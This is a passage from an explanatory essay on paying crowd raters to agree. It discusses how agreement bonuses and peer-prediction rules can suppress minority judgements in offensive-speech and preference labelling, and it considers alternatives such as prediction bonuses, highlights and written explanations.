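Whether the offended rater should conform depends on what the requester wants to know. If a company wants its typical user's reaction, "not offensive" is the right answer, and a plain agreement bonus rewards it. If five raters each gave their own reaction, a majority would say "offensive" about 6% of the time by chance, which would never happen if all five correctly predicted the common reaction. The bonus can also help people set their own interests aside, as it did in the second experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues.

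If a researcher wants to know how many people take offence, the same bonus could reduce the measured share from 20% to zero. It could also mislead a platform if the offended 20% are the people the comment attacks. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) likewise propose giving some groups' judgements more weight in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*. A platform that agrees with them could still pay raters for reporting a common perception, but it would have to reward them for matching members of the targeted group instead of random peers.

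None of these analyses compares labels collected with and without an agreement bonus. They show how many minority labels a bonus would put at risk, but not how many raters would change their answers. The experiments with bonuses don't measure the resulting loss of minority labels either, because Fallucchi and colleagues asked even unpaid raters for predictions, and König-Kersting compared only overall patterns of answers.

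### Raters who agree and are wrong

Even when the goal is to find a common perception, raters can agree on a mistaken idea of it. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected labels for 2,310 YouTube comments on American political news, aiming for 20 raters per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Raters said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought supporters of the other parties would find it.

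Of the pairs of political groups, Democrats and Independents agreed most about what they personally found offensive, but the kappa between their majority labels was only 0.43. On comments about guns, some pairs agreed less often than they would by chance. Weerasooriya and colleagues chose many comments on which automatic classifiers disagreed, so people would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

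Democrats and Independents also largely agreed with each other about what Republicans would find offensive, but their predictions matched Republicans' own answers poorly. A bonus for agreeing would have rewarded this shared misconception.

A requester can reduce this risk by recruiting raters from the population of interest, but an open call may not be enough. In a pilot without political quotas, 66% of the raters were Democrats and 23% were Republicans, so a Republican's randomly chosen peer would have been a Democrat about two thirds of the time.

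*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels can also contradict each other. Suppose two nearly identical comments go to different groups of three raters. If one group has two strict raters and the other has only one, the comments may get opposite labels even though every rater applied a consistent standard. Paying raters a bonus for agreeing with the rest of their group could make both labels unanimous without removing the contradiction.

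### Matching raters with similar peers

One way to protect a minority is to compare its members with people who are likely to share their views. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a rule for people in a social network. With a scale of one point per match, it pays

(1 for matching a friend) − (1 for matching a non-friend).

Suppose 60% of a rater's friends recognise a coded insult, but only 10% of other people do. A rater who recognises it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points for writing "offensive" and 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 for writing "not offensive". The honest answer earns more points even though most people would disagree with it. If friends and non-friends all find a comment offensive, the two terms cancel and either answer earns nothing.

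Chen and colleagues tested the rule on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, about 32% of whom listened to Lady Gaga. Users who honestly reported whether they listened to her would have earned an average of 0.37 on a scale from −2 to 2, while random answers would have earned almost nothing. The payments were simulated, so the result shows that friends' tastes were similar enough for the rule to reward honesty, but it doesn't show whether people would respond to that reward.

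Requesters rarely know which of their raters are friends. They could match people by demographic group instead, but the evidence above suggests that this would be crude. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that group identity doesn't uniformly predict how individuals label. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, similarly notes that opinions differ within groups. Matching by group also requires workers to disclose personal information.

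Past labels may be a better guide. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models that group raters by how often they have agreed. These models predicted labels better than models trained on majority votes or on each rater's labels separately. However, using such groups to decide bonuses would create a new weakness. The requester would match two workers who always write "not offensive", because they agree perfectly, and would also match two workers who copy the same chatbot.

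Preference labelling has its own version of the problem. Chen and colleagues also designed a rule for comparisons, which relies on most people ranking the options in a similar order. Suppose Ann compares a detailed chatbot answer with a brief one, Ben compares a medium-length answer with the brief one, and Cara compares the medium-length answer with the detailed one. The rule then works as follows, again with one point per match:

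- If Ann picks the detailed answer, she gains a point if Ben rejects the brief one and loses a point if Cara rejects the detailed one.
- If Ann picks the brief answer, she gains a point if Ben also picks it and loses a point if Cara picks the detailed one.

Suppose 70% of people prefer longer answers and 30% prefer shorter ones. If Ann prefers shorter answers, an honest choice earns her 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a false one earns 0.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people with unusual tastes may gain by misreporting when opinions are polarised.

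They tested this rule on sushi rankings from 249 people, chosen partly for their similar backgrounds. Honest answers would have earned more than three quarters of them a positive payment, but the rest would have earned nothing or lost points. The rule also performed well in less uniform groups. These results are encouraging for judgements of quality on which people broadly agree, but the rule doesn't protect those who disagree.

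### Asking for an opinion and a prediction

Requesters can also ask raters both what they think and what they expect others to think, as the Bayesian Truth Serum does. A minority then scores poorly when other people overestimate its size. If everyone predicts that 30% will find the comment offensive and only 20% do, "offensive" scores −0.41 and "not offensive" scores 0.13. This is a risk in political labelling, since the groups in Weerasooriya and colleagues' study often misjudged each other.

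A simpler approach is to pay a flat fee for the opinion and a bonus only for an accurate prediction. An offended rater can then write "offensive" and predict that 80% will disagree, without losing money for either answer. The bonus still gives the rater a reason to read the comment. Weerasooriya and colleagues collected both kinds of answer for a flat 10 cents per comment. This shows that asking both questions is practical, but not how a bonus would affect the answers. Some raters might still adjust their opinion to look consistent with their prediction.

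Organisciak tested two methods for tasks that serve one person's taste, such as recommendations. One matched the person with workers who had similar tastes, and the other asked workers to predict what the person would like. Both were promising. Matching suited long-term work, while prediction suited tasks with many possible answers, and workers enjoyed predicting more.

### Paying for evidence of reading

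A requester who mainly wants people to read carefully can pay for signs of reading that don't depend on the label. One possibility is a bonus for highlighting the same words as other workers. In HateXplain, on posts that divided workers between "hate speech" and "offensive", the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped as much as those of pairs who agreed, so this bonus would have paid dissenters about as well as everyone else. Workers might learn to highlight the most obvious slur and stop reading, so the requester would still need to include comments whose meaning depends on the whole sentence.

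Written explanations provide more information than labels alone but cost more to check. VariErr NLI, a dataset in the 2025 shared task, was designed to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged whether each label and explanation made sense together, which took 7,732 further judgements, four per explanation. A requester could pay for explanations that other annotators accept as valid, even if those annotators would have chosen a different label. Unsupervised workers could have a chatbot write the explanations, so this would work better with a small group the requester can observe.
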